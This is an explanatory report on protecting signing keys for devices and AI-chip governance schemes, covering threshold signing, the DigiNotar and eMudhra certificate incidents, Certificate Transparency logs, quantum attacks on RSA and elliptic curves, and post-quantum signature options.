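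Keystone told owners that a wallet delivered before 20 October was genuine if it passed the check. If a wallet with the old key arrived later, Keystone could not rule out a counterfeit even if it passed, and asked the owner to contact support before using it. The cut-off date is doubtful because Keystone discovered the intrusion on 20 October but has not said when it began, so a counterfeit could in principle have arrived earlier. The attacker had also obtained 25,964 purchase records with names and addresses, which would help a counterfeiter choose targets.

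### Dividing a key among several holders

Quorum signing is the main protection against theft for keys that stay with an organisation. A device accepts an order only if at least k of n authorised holders have signed it. Petrie (2025) recommends this in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, for a design that gives each AI chip thousands of small circuits that stop the chip working unless it has a current operating licence. Anyone who stole the authorisation key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate in issuing them.

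A device can store several public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the holders can split one private key among themselves. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x passes through the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and each holder receives one point. Any two points determine the line, which gives 7 when x = 0, but a line through only one known point could have any value there. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and a scheme that requires five of nine holders uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

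If the holders had to reassemble the key before signing, a thief could wait and steal it then. Newer methods let each holder produce part of a signature without revealing their share. The holders can also create the shares together, so nobody ever has the whole key. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) applies this idea to a group of smart cards. The cards generate their secrets after leaving the factory, so the facility that prepares them has to load the right code but handles no secrets.

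Suppose a thief needs five shares out of nine, and each share has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a given year. There are 126 ways to choose five shares from nine. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing exactly five is

126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000000012,

or about 1 in 80 million. Losing six or more is so unlikely that it barely changes the result.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that each share is compromised independently of the others. But all nine holders might buy the same model of hardware security module, and a flaw like ROCA or EUCLEAK could then expose every share. One technician might also service five of the vaults. The table gives the yearly chance that a thief obtains enough shares under different assumptions.

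| Arrangement | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| One key with one holder | 1 in 100 |
| Five of nine, independent holders | 1 in 80 million |
| Five of nine, all using one module model, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a thief exploits a flaw in it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five of nine, three holders on each of three models, with the same chance of a flaw in each | 1 in 135,000 |
| Five of nine, but one technician can copy five shares and has a 1 in 100 chance of being bribed | 1 in 100 |

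A thief can also steal the shares over several years. If nobody notices the thefts and the holders never renew their shares, the chance that a thief has five shares after ten years is about 1 in 1,400, even if the holders are independent. Holders can prevent this buildup by regularly creating new shares of the same private key, which makes the old shares useless. The public key stays the same, so this works even for devices that store it in fuses.

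A thief could also trick the holders of key shares into signing. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet that required several signatures. Attackers had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so the signers approved a transfer they did not understand. If nine governments all sign whatever firmware one build server sends them, an intruder on that server can get nine valid signatures without stealing any shares. To prevent this, each holder would need to examine the source code and build the firmware independently.

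Quorum signing protects the authority to issue commands to devices. It would not have protected Keystone, because every wallet contained the secret and needed it to operate.

### When a state withholds its signature

In an international agreement, the key holders might be rival states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the FlexHEG study, suggests requiring k of n parties to approve new rules for AI chips, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. But this requirement may also allow a party to block a good update.

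Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could exploit this. It secretly finds a flaw that lets it free many of its own chips from the rules. The other states then want to change the rules or repair the firmware, but the cheating state refuses to sign, which leaves it the only one not bound by the agreement. If firmware also expires every few months, the cheating state could refuse to approve any update, and everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept running.

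The proposed remedy for the second danger is to let a smaller group, such as a majority of the states, extend the life of the existing firmware. This would keep the other states' chips running, but they would still have the flaw and follow the old rules. A group with enough signatures could also publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old firmware for some of its own data centres. *Technical Options* notes that although a signature is easy to prove by showing it, proving that nobody has signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

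Removing a single holder's veto also makes forgery easier. If an order needs k of n signatures, a thief has to steal k shares to forge one, while n − k + 1 holders can block one by refusing to sign. The two numbers add up to n + 1. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it takes five thefts to forge an order and five refusals to block one. Raising the threshold to eight makes forgery harder, but then any two holders can block a repair.

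States might accept a low threshold if they trusted one another, but Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto. Without a veto, the other states could agree on rules that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. A lower threshold for urgent repairs alone would not fully solve this, because a chip cannot reliably distinguish a repair from a new restriction labelled as one.

Aarne and Petrie also estimate when a state would gain by cheating. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and treat both losing an AI race and a catastrophe as worth 0. Cheating is then unattractive if

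value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If that chance is normally 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.81. If withholding a signature raised it to 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would fail. These values are guesses, and in the model, conquest by a rival is no better than catastrophe. Still, the example shows why a secret flaw matters more when the other states cannot free their own chips quickly.

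For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify what chips are doing would probably be more stable than agreements that enforce rules through the chips. If one state cheats under a verification agreement, the others can abandon the limits immediately, without anyone's signature. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is also a weakness, because it would remove the limits on dangerous AI development all at once.

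### Separate keys for separate batches

Petrie also recommends using different authorisation keys for different batches of chips. If a regulator divided a million chips into 100 batches of 10,000, a thief with one key could issue licences for only 1 per cent of them.

If a million chips are divided evenly among 100 keys, each theft exposes only 10,000 chips, but thefts become more frequent. With a 1 per cent yearly risk for each key and independent thefts, the chance of losing at least one key in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The average number of chips exposed each year is 10,000, the same as with a single key. The regulator trades a small chance of losing control of every chip for frequent smaller losses, which is worthwhile if it can find and replace 10,000 chips but not a million.

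The 10,000 chips that share a key should not all go to one customer, who could use them as a complete cluster. If the manufacturer mixed the batches before delivery, a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about 100 from each batch, and one stolen key would free only about 100 chips in that cluster. The regulator would also have to store the keys separately, because a hundred keys in the same security module would give little protection against someone who broke into it.

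## Certificate authorities and public logs

A quorum makes a stolen key less useful, because a device requires several signatures before it carries out a command. Web browsers, by contrast, trust many certificate authorities, and any one of them can vouch for any website. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar exploited this to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Browser makers now require authorities to record certificates in public logs. This requirement protected browser users in October 2026, when a researcher found that eight private keys of the Indian authority eMudhra were numbers below 256. However, much other software never checks the logs.

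### Any authority, any website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks the site's certificate against a trust store, a list of root certificates that the browser's maker has chosen. Certificate authorities usually keep a root's private key offline and use it only to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys sign the certificates for websites. The browser accepts the site if it can follow the signatures up to any root in its list.

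It makes no difference which authority the bank chose, because an authority in the Netherlands can certify an address in California, and so can most of the intermediates below it. Each new authority adds another target without strengthening the rest. If each authority has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of certifying an impostor, independently of the others, then with ten authorities the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5 per cent. With a hundred it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

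A website's owner can publish a list of the authorities allowed to certify it. But authorities, rather than browsers, check that list, so an intruder who controls an authority can ignore it.

Authorities can also let someone else issue certificates by signing an intermediate certificate for them. Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013) describes an intermediate under the French cybersecurity agency's root that was used in a traffic-inspection device to make certificates for websites the device's owner did not control. After a similar case involving the Chinese authority CNNIC, Google (2015) wrote that CNNIC had delegated its authority "to an organization that was not fit to hold it", and stopped recognising CNNIC's roots.

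### DigiNotar

The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar breach for the interior ministry and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in August 2012. On 17 June 2011 the intruder got in through outdated software on DigiNotar's public web servers, and two weeks later reached the network that held the certificate-issuing servers. DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware security modules, so the intruder could not simply copy them. But the modules were active and signed what the issuing servers sent them. From 10 July the intruder created at least 531 false certificates, including one valid for any address ending in google.com.

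DigiNotar noticed some of the false certificates on 19 July during a routine check. It revoked the ones it could find, missed the one for Google, and told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government. It had no reliable list of what it had signed, because the intruder had controlled the servers that kept the records.

In August somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections in Iran. Browsers that received it checked with DigiNotar's server whether it was still valid, and Fox-IT later used the records of those checks to estimate the number of victims. The checks came from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The interceptor could read people's email and copy the login cookies that open a mailbox without a password. The attack was discovered only because Chrome contained a short list of the keys that Google's own sites were allowed to use. An Iranian user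 saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google help forum.

DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, almost six weeks after it first noticed the intrusion, and browser makers began removing its roots. The removals caused serious trouble for the Dutch state, which used DigiNotar's certificates for public websites and for automatic links between agencies' computers. The government at first persuaded browser makers to keep accepting certificates DigiNotar had issued under the state's own root. Then Fox-IT also found traces of the intruder on the server that issued those certificates, and in the early hours of 3 September the interior minister announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar.

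Officials told people not to use government sites that showed a warning, while agencies hurried to find and replace their certificates. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week to keep services running, so Dutch users were among the last to get protection from DigiNotar's failure. The Dutch certificate authority went bankrupt later that month.

### How Certificate Transparency works

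Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that website owners could discover false certificates without relying on a certificate authority's records. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly finished copy to several public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject a publicly trusted certificate that lacks timestamps from enough logs, generally at least two. Monitors, who may be individuals or companies, read every new log entry and alert website owners to certificates they did not order.

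A log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but is not supposed to change or delete them. Outsiders can check this because the log is a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each certificate, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one is left. The operator then signs and publishes this top hash.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, and each hash has only two digits. The log combines two hashes by adding 7 times the left one to 3 times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The first pair, 14 and 62, gives 98 + 186 = 284, so the combined hash is 84.

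| Part of the tree | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| All eight certificates | 12 |
| Groups of four | 52, 16 |
| Pairs | 84, 88, 42, 74 |
| Single certificates | 14, 62, 35, 81, 27, 51, 93, 41 |

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log without anyone having to download the rest. For the third certificate, whose hash is 35, the operator supplies 81, 84 and 16. The person checking combines 35 with 81 to get 88, then 84 with 88 to get 52, then 52 with 16 to get 12, which matches the published top hash. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

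A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. When the log held only six certificates, its top hash was 52 combined with 42, or 90. To prove that those six haven't changed, the operator supplies 52, 42 and 74. The first two give the old top hash, 90. Combining 42 with 74 gives 16, and combining 52 with 16 gives the new top hash, 12. If the operator had replaced the third certificate with one whose hash was 36, the hash of the first group of four would have been 73 instead of 52, and the old top hash would have come out as 37. Someone could find other numbers that fit this toy rule, but nobody knows how to do that with a real hash function.

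A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, one for the victim of an attack and one for everybody else. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. People who have seen different versions need to compare their top hashes to detect the fraud.

Public logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. An intruder can log the certificate, collect the timestamps and use the certificate until a monitor notices and browser makers block it. The logs shorten that period and leave evidence, which discourages attackers who need secrecy. If browsers had required logging in 2011, Google could have learned of the false DigiNotar certificate within about a day, instead of seven weeks later from a user in Iran. DigiNotar would also have had an outside record of what the intruder had signed.

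### eMudhra's eight keys

eMudhra sells certificates under the emSign brand through companies in India, the Netherlands and the United States. In April 2025 it created keys for eight new intermediate certificates, six for websites and two for signing software. Sectigo, another authority, then cross-signed them, issuing a second certificate for each of the same public keys. Software that trusted Sectigo's old root would therefore accept them too.

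The keys use the elliptic curve P-384. A private key is a number d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on the curve and the multiplication follows the curve's own rules. Working out d from the public key is impractical if d is a random number of about 116 digits. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, found that eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. He computed 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key, which takes at most 255 steps, and recovered all eight in less than a second on a laptop. Formal checks had not caught the flaw because even 4 × G is a valid point on the curve.

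Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) attributes the compromise, which early press reports treated as an unexplained theft, to keys generated with too little randomness. According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), eMudhra explained that a script error had produced a weak set of keys alongside the intended ones. The two sets had similar labels, and staff put the weak ones into the certificate requests. For almost 18 months, anyone could have worked out the private key from one of these public certificates, without stealing it, and used it to impersonate any website, including sites that had never dealt with eMudhra.

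Sectigo had nearly found the problem in June 2025, when it noticed that the signatures on eMudhra's revocation lists for the six website intermediates did not match the certificates. eMudhra's email filter quarantined Sectigo's first warning. In Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra* (2025), eMudhra explained that a manual process had used the wrong key. eMudhra published lists with matching signatures on 6 June and added automatic checks, and Mozilla closed the case as fixed. However, only a certificate's own private key can produce a matching signature, so eMudhra must have signed the corrected lists with the weak keys. The new checks tested whether signatures matched the certificates, which could not reveal a predictable key.

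### Who got the warning

A researcher whom Mozilla credits only as Wayne reported the keys on 17 October 2026 and proved he had them by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each one. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that Chrome's team received the message at 18:05 UTC and had blocked the six website keys by 19:45. Chrome blocked the public keys instead of individual certificates, so the block also covered Sectigo's copies.

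eMudhra revoked its certificates on 18 October and Sectigo revoked its copies a day later, according to MK, in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Revocation by the authority has no effect on software that never asks whether a certificate is still valid. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a page by a Mozilla cryptography engineer, tracked how different products dealt with the problem.

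| Software | How protection arrived | When, in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A block list that the browser fetches by itself | 17th, 1 hour 40 minutes after the report reached Google |
| Firefox | A block list that the browser fetches by itself | 17th, 2 hours 53 minutes after the report reached Mozilla |
| Apple and Microsoft systems | The companies' own revocation data | 19th and 20th |
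| Ubuntu, the Go language, Python's certificate bundle | A new release that somebody has to install | Available by the 20th |
| The curl download tool built into macOS | Manual editing of a system file | No update by the 20th |
| Devices that cannot update | None | Never |

Protection can vary even on a single computer. Apple had blocked the certificates on macOS, but curl reads a separate list of roots and does not check for revocation.

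The Hacker News also reports that no website certificate under the six intermediates had appeared in the public logs before Chrome's block. A browser that enforced logging would therefore have rejected any forgery. This is strong evidence that browser users were safe, but it doesn't cover software that accepts unlogged certificates. Helme lists curl, Python, Java, Git and package managers among the programs that by default check neither logs nor revocation. Some installers download a program over a connection without these checks and run it without checking a separate signature, so a forged certificate could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. India's computer emergency response team had seen no malicious use by 21 October, but an attack on such software might have left no public trace.

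Mozilla also removed eMudhra's root from the trust store it shares with other software. Jackson explains in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Firefox did not need the removal, but programs without its block list did. He warned that those programs would be unable to reach some legitimate servers until the servers' owners changed certificates. Many trust-store operators could respond only by removing the root, as with DigiNotar.

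### The argument over small devices

Helme warned that cameras, routers, cars, medical devices and payment terminals that cannot update would keep trusting the weak keys until 2039. Russ Cox, a programmer known for his work on Go, wrote that attackers could now intercept these devices' connections "forever". In *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Mangum (2026) agreed that the warnings were probably correct for devices running Linux, but argued that devices built on microcontrollers (very small single-chip computers) had probably escaped direct harm.

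A camera that runs Linux often includes the same long list of trusted root certificates as a desktop computer. A microcontroller has little memory and may connect only to its maker's servers, so its maker can store just the one or two roots those servers use. A thermostat that trusts only one authority's root would reject a certificate from any other authority, such as eMudhra. But if the trusted authority fails or retires its root, a thermostat that nobody can update may lose contact with its maker.

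An attacker also has to get between the device and its server. Even then, a device that checks a separate signature on new firmware will reject a forgery. A governed chip should likewise check the signature on each licence or update, because a secure connection does not prove that either is genuine.

### The November follow-up

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the website-certificate business. According to Otto's *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (2026), the company's chairman cited compliance costs and free competitors, and complained that social media had brought scrutiny "out of proportion" to the unit's importance. eMudhra's shares had fallen 40 per cent in two days. The company later appointed KPMG to carry out an outside review (webindia123, *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident*,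 2026).

Chrome removed the root above the weak intermediates but at first kept another eMudhra root, G1. In November the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would reject certificates under G1 whose earliest log timestamp was later than 16 November. eMudhra had not convinced the Chrome team that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight more certificate authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust.

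Certificates logged under G1 before Chrome's deadline keep working. An authority can put any date in a certificate, but it does not control the logs' timestamps. Chrome could therefore stop accepting new certificates from eMudhra without cutting off existing customers, which browser makers could not do with DigiNotar. A false certificate logged before the deadline would also keep working, but monitors could find it.

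### Logs for firmware and orders

A Merkle tree can hold firmware hashes as easily as certificates. A manufacturer would log each release, and devices would refuse firmware without an inclusion proof, even if its signature was valid. Parts of this already exist. Google publishes a log of system images for its Pixel phones, and Apple's devices send certain AI requests only to Apple servers that attest to running software listed in a public log.

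Such a log would make a stolen signing key harder to use in secret. If MSI's computers had required logged firmware, someone using MSI's leaked keys would have had to publish the hash of each forgery, and MSI could have spotted an entry that matched none of its releases. The log would also make it difficult for a maker to secretly send special firmware to one customer.

Firmware is harder to monitor than certificates, however. Google can recognise a certificate for google.com that it did not order, but nobody can tell what a program does from its hash. If the maker itself signs harmful firmware, by mistake or under pressure from a state, outsiders can detect the harm only by examining the code. They would also need to confirm that the device runs the code they examined, by rebuilding the firmware from its source and getting an identical file.

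Governance orders suit a log better because they can be short and readable, such as "stop batch 42 until 1 March". If chips obeyed only logged orders, owners and governments could see every order the authority had given the chips. Logging would also make it easier to catch states that secretly extended old firmware for their own data centres, a danger in the FlexHEG design. If chips ignored unlogged extensions, other states would only need to check the log for extensions. This check would not work against a state that had used a flaw in the chips to disable the logging rule.

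A log is also of limited use against orders that do immediate damage. Blocking a false certificate stops further harm, but by the time monitors see an order to brick a million chips, it may be too late to save any of them. Chips could wait 48 hours after a destructive order is logged before obeying it, which would give other key holders time to cancel it. The same delay would make an emergency stop much less useful, so it makes more sense for chips to obey temporary stops at once and delay only irreversible orders.

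The logs' keys would become part of the shared root of trust. If every chip required an entry in one particular log, an attacker who took that log offline could block all repairs. Browsers reduce this risk by accepting timestamps from several logs and updating their list of logs, but a chip could not replace log keys stored in its fuses.

### What a device can check offline

A device that is rarely online can still check an inclusion proof. An engineer could bring the firmware, the signatures, the signed top hash and the proof on a memory stick. For a log with a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, which even a small microcontroller can handle.

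The device cannot tell whether everyone else sees the same version of the log. Independent witnesses could check that each new top hash is consistent with the last one and then sign it. If the device required signatures from three of five witnesses, an attacker would have to corrupt or deceive three of them to show it a false version. The device could also remember the last top hash it accepted and demand a consistency proof at each update, even after several years offline. An attacker who had once shown it a false version would then have to keep doing so, because the device would reject the real log the next time it saw it. That rejection would expose the attack, though only after the device had run the false firmware.

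An offline device also cannot easily check whether its information is current. If the maker has withdrawn a release, an attacker who controls the connection or the memory stick can leave out the withdrawal notice. A version counter stops the device from going back to older firmware, but does not show that newer firmware exists. A reliable clock would let the device reject a top hash that was too old, but the device would then need regular outside contact to keep working. An honest owner who lost that contact would be locked out along with the attacker.

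## Broken algorithms and keys that cannot be changed

Stealing one maker's signing key doesn't help an attacker against other makers' devices, but breaking a signature algorithm lets the attacker compute private keys from public ones. That compromises every key of that type at once, however well the makers generated and guarded them. The ROCA flaw made this possible for RSA keys generated by one company's library. A large enough quantum computer would make it possible for RSA and elliptic-curve keys in general, which sign most of the firmware in today's devices. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

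Most protections against key theft do not help when the algorithm itself is broken. Storing a private key in a vault is useless if an attacker can calculate it elsewhere. If a device requires signatures from five holders, the attacker has to calculate five private keys instead of one. Replacing a key achieves nothing if the new key is of the same type. Even a public log may fail, because its operator also signs the timestamps and top hashes, usually with an elliptic-curve key.

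### How a quantum computer finds a private key

RSA is secure only while nobody can factor the public number N. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor N by finding how often a sequence repeats.

For N = 35, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 9, 27, 11, 33, 29, 17, 16, 13, 4, 12 and 1 when divided by 35, and this sequence repeats every 12 steps. The power halfway through, 3⁶, leaves 29. Subtracting 1 gives 28, which shares the factor 7 with 35, and adding 1 gives 30, which shares the factor 5.

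For a 2048-bit number, an ordinary computer has no practical way to find the length of the cycle. A quantum computer can process a combination of all the exponents at once and make the results interfere, so that a measurement probably gives a number from which the length can be calculated. Some attempts fail and must be repeated. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) is a computer-checked treatment of the attack on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a common elliptic curve. It allows each factoring attempt a failure rate of up to one half, so three attempts would all fail at most one time in eight.

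Elliptic-curve keys have a similar weakness. The public key is P = d × G, where d is the private key and G is a fixed public point. The sum a × G + b × P stays the same whenever a rises by d and b falls by 1, so a quantum computer that finds this repetition also finds d. Hash functions have no such repetition, so a 256-bit hash in a chip's fuses should remain safe.

### The size of the machine

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that it takes hundreds of physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, but with a longer running time of less than a week. The calculation uses about 1,400 logical qubits and is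 run about nine times, for 12 hours each. The estimate assumes one error per thousand operations.

Several teams published lower estimates in 2026. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, kept Gidney's hardware model and reduced the time. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting qubits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and its main estimate assumes that this kind never occurs. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses individual atoms, which a machine can move around but which work more slowly than superconducting qubits.

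| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor one RSA-2048 number |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Sharma and Lau, smaller machine | 997,000 | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, fastest machine | 3.2 million | 16 hours |
| Cat qubits | 23,000 | 3.1 days |
| Atoms, highly parallel design | 102,000 | 97 days |

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. That has held so far, because the much lower estimates all assume different hardware. A qubit count alone can also mislead, because a machine with few qubits may be very slow. Sharma and Lau estimate that one compact atomic design would take about 25 years to break each key, too slow to be useful to most attackers.

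Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer could break them. The atomic study estimates 19,000 to 26,000 qubits for a 256-bit curve, compared with 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048. Estonia's switch to elliptic curves in 2017 solved its immediate problem but left the cards with keys that a quantum computer would probably break first.

Nobody has built anything close to these machines. Google's Willow chip, presented in December 2024, had 105 qubits. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in one array as qubits, but did not run error-corrected calculations on them. On 1 December 2026, Martin (2026) still described code-breaking quantum computers as a future technology in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

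### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the agencies said these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

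Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security".

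In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They brought forward the deadline for changing their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

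The companies say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics. NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards after assessing the results Anthropic reported. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) cites two unnamed people, quoted by the Financial Times, who said the findings did not break RSA-2048 either, though their statement covers only one algorithm at one key length.

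A chipmaker therefore cannot tell from the public statements whether the algorithm in its own products is sound. The secrecy probably delays attackers, since Bernstein and Lange needed only a day to work out the main ideas of ROCA once they knew which keys were weak. But Whitehouse's reassurance was meant for people worried about their bank accounts, and if governments enforced an international agreement through AI chips, national security agencies would be among the most likely attackers.

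A mathematical discovery that breaks an algorithm can come with much less warning than a quantum computer, which takes years of visible engineering to build. Governments and companies can track the number of working qubits, but they have no comparable measure of how close someone is to a new method of attack.

### Why signatures need early action

Encrypted messages are already at risk, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them when a better attack exists. The NSA says adversaries are doing this, in an advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Forged signatures, however, only threaten devices that are still in use when forgery becomes possible, so someone who learns to forge firmware in 2036 gains nothing against a chip scrapped in 2035.

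This makes signatures look less urgent, but makers of long-lived devices have to choose an algorithm long before anyone can attack it. Suppose a company finishes designing a chip in 2027, sells it from 2028 to 2031, and expects each one to work for ten years. The last chips go out of use in 2041, so the signature algorithm chosen in 2027 has to stay secure for 14 years.

A chip that can generate a new type of attestation key needs an authority to certify that the new key belongs to it. The chip can prove this remotely by signing the request with its old key, but only until attackers can compute old private keys from public certificates. After that, a forged request looks the same as a genuine one, and the authority would have to inspect each chip in person or rely on a second secret that the attack did not expose.

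### What a chip can replace

Secure boot depends on several parts, and some of them are easier to change than others.

| Part of the chip | Possible change after manufacture |
|---|---|
| Mask ROM, with the first checking code and sometimes the public keys | None |
| Fuses holding the hash of a public key | The maker can blow more fuses, which spoils the hash, but cannot write a new one |
| A blank slot of unused fuses | One new hash, once |
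| A revocation fuse, which tells the boot ROM to ignore a slot | One permanent change |
| Checking code in flash memory | Any number of changes, by whoever can sign an update |

Petrie's proposed off-switch would store the authority's public keys in mask ROM, because someone could write the wrong keys into fuses after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. Mask ROM avoids that risk, but it also makes it impossible to replace a key in a chip already sold.

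Spare slots make it possible to replace a key, as long as the boot ROM can check the new key's signatures. A blank slot can store the hash of any public key, whatever its algorithm, since the hash is always 256 bits long. But if the ROM contains only code for ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature algorithm, it cannot use a post-quantum key, so the spare slots help if a key is stolen but not if ECDSA is broken.

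A chip might have four key slots, all filled at the factory. The maker keeps the four private keys in separate vaults and signs firmware with key 1. Slots 1, 2 and 3 each have a revocation fuse, but slot 4 has none, because a chip that accepted no keys could never start again.

| Year | Event | Keys the chip still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | The chip goes on sale | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2030 | A thief copies key 1, and the maker moves to key 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
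| 2033 | A flaw in a security module exposes key 2, and the maker moves to key 3 | 3, 4 |
| 2037 | Somebody breaks ECDSA, and the maker moves to key 4 | 4 |

To replace a key, the maker sends out firmware signed with the next one. The chip must start successfully with that firmware before it blows the old key's fuse, because otherwise a faulty update would brick it. Any chip that misses the 2030 update keeps accepting firmware from the thief.

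The thief could also use key 1 to sign firmware that blows the revocation fuses for keys 2 and 3, or corrupts slot 4, and so take control of the chip from its maker. The boot ROM can reduce this danger by locking the later slots before other firmware runs, and by revoking a key only if a later key has signed the order. Key 4 then becomes the most powerful key and needs the strongest protection, even though the maker may not use it for years.

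The replacement in 2037 works only if key 4 is not an ECDSA key. The hash in the fuses would hide an unused ECDSA public key only until the maker had to publish it with the first firmware signed with it. An attacker could then calculate the private key too. Slot 4 therefore needs a different type of key from the start, and the boot ROM needs the code to check that key's signatures. After the third replacement the chip has no spare keys, so the maker could not replace key 4 if it were stolen.

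### Choosing a new signature

NIST has approved several signature algorithms that should resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of finding certain short distances between points in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA and LMS depend only on hash functions. The table compares one common version of each with ECDSA.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Main limit |
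|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer would break it |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | Cryptographers have studied its mathematics for less time |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Signing is slow |
| LMS, with a tree of 1,024 keys | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 1,024 signatures, and the signer must never use a one-time key twice |

Even a 7,856-byte signature is small compared with several megabytes of firmware. The limit on LMS is more serious and comes from how its signatures work.

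An LMS private key contains many one-time keys, each made of 34 secret values. The signer hashes every secret 255 times and publishes a fingerprint of the results. To sign firmware, the signer splits the firmware's 256-bit hash into 32 digits between 0 and 255. For a digit of 200, the signer reveals that digit's secret after 200 hashes, and a device hashes it 55 more times to check that it reaches the right final value. Anyone could hash the revealed value once more to turn 200 into 201, so the last two secrets sign a checksum that falls whenever the other digits rise. A forger would have to run a hash backwards to lower the checksum, and cannot do so. A Merkle tree combines all the one-time keys into a single public key.

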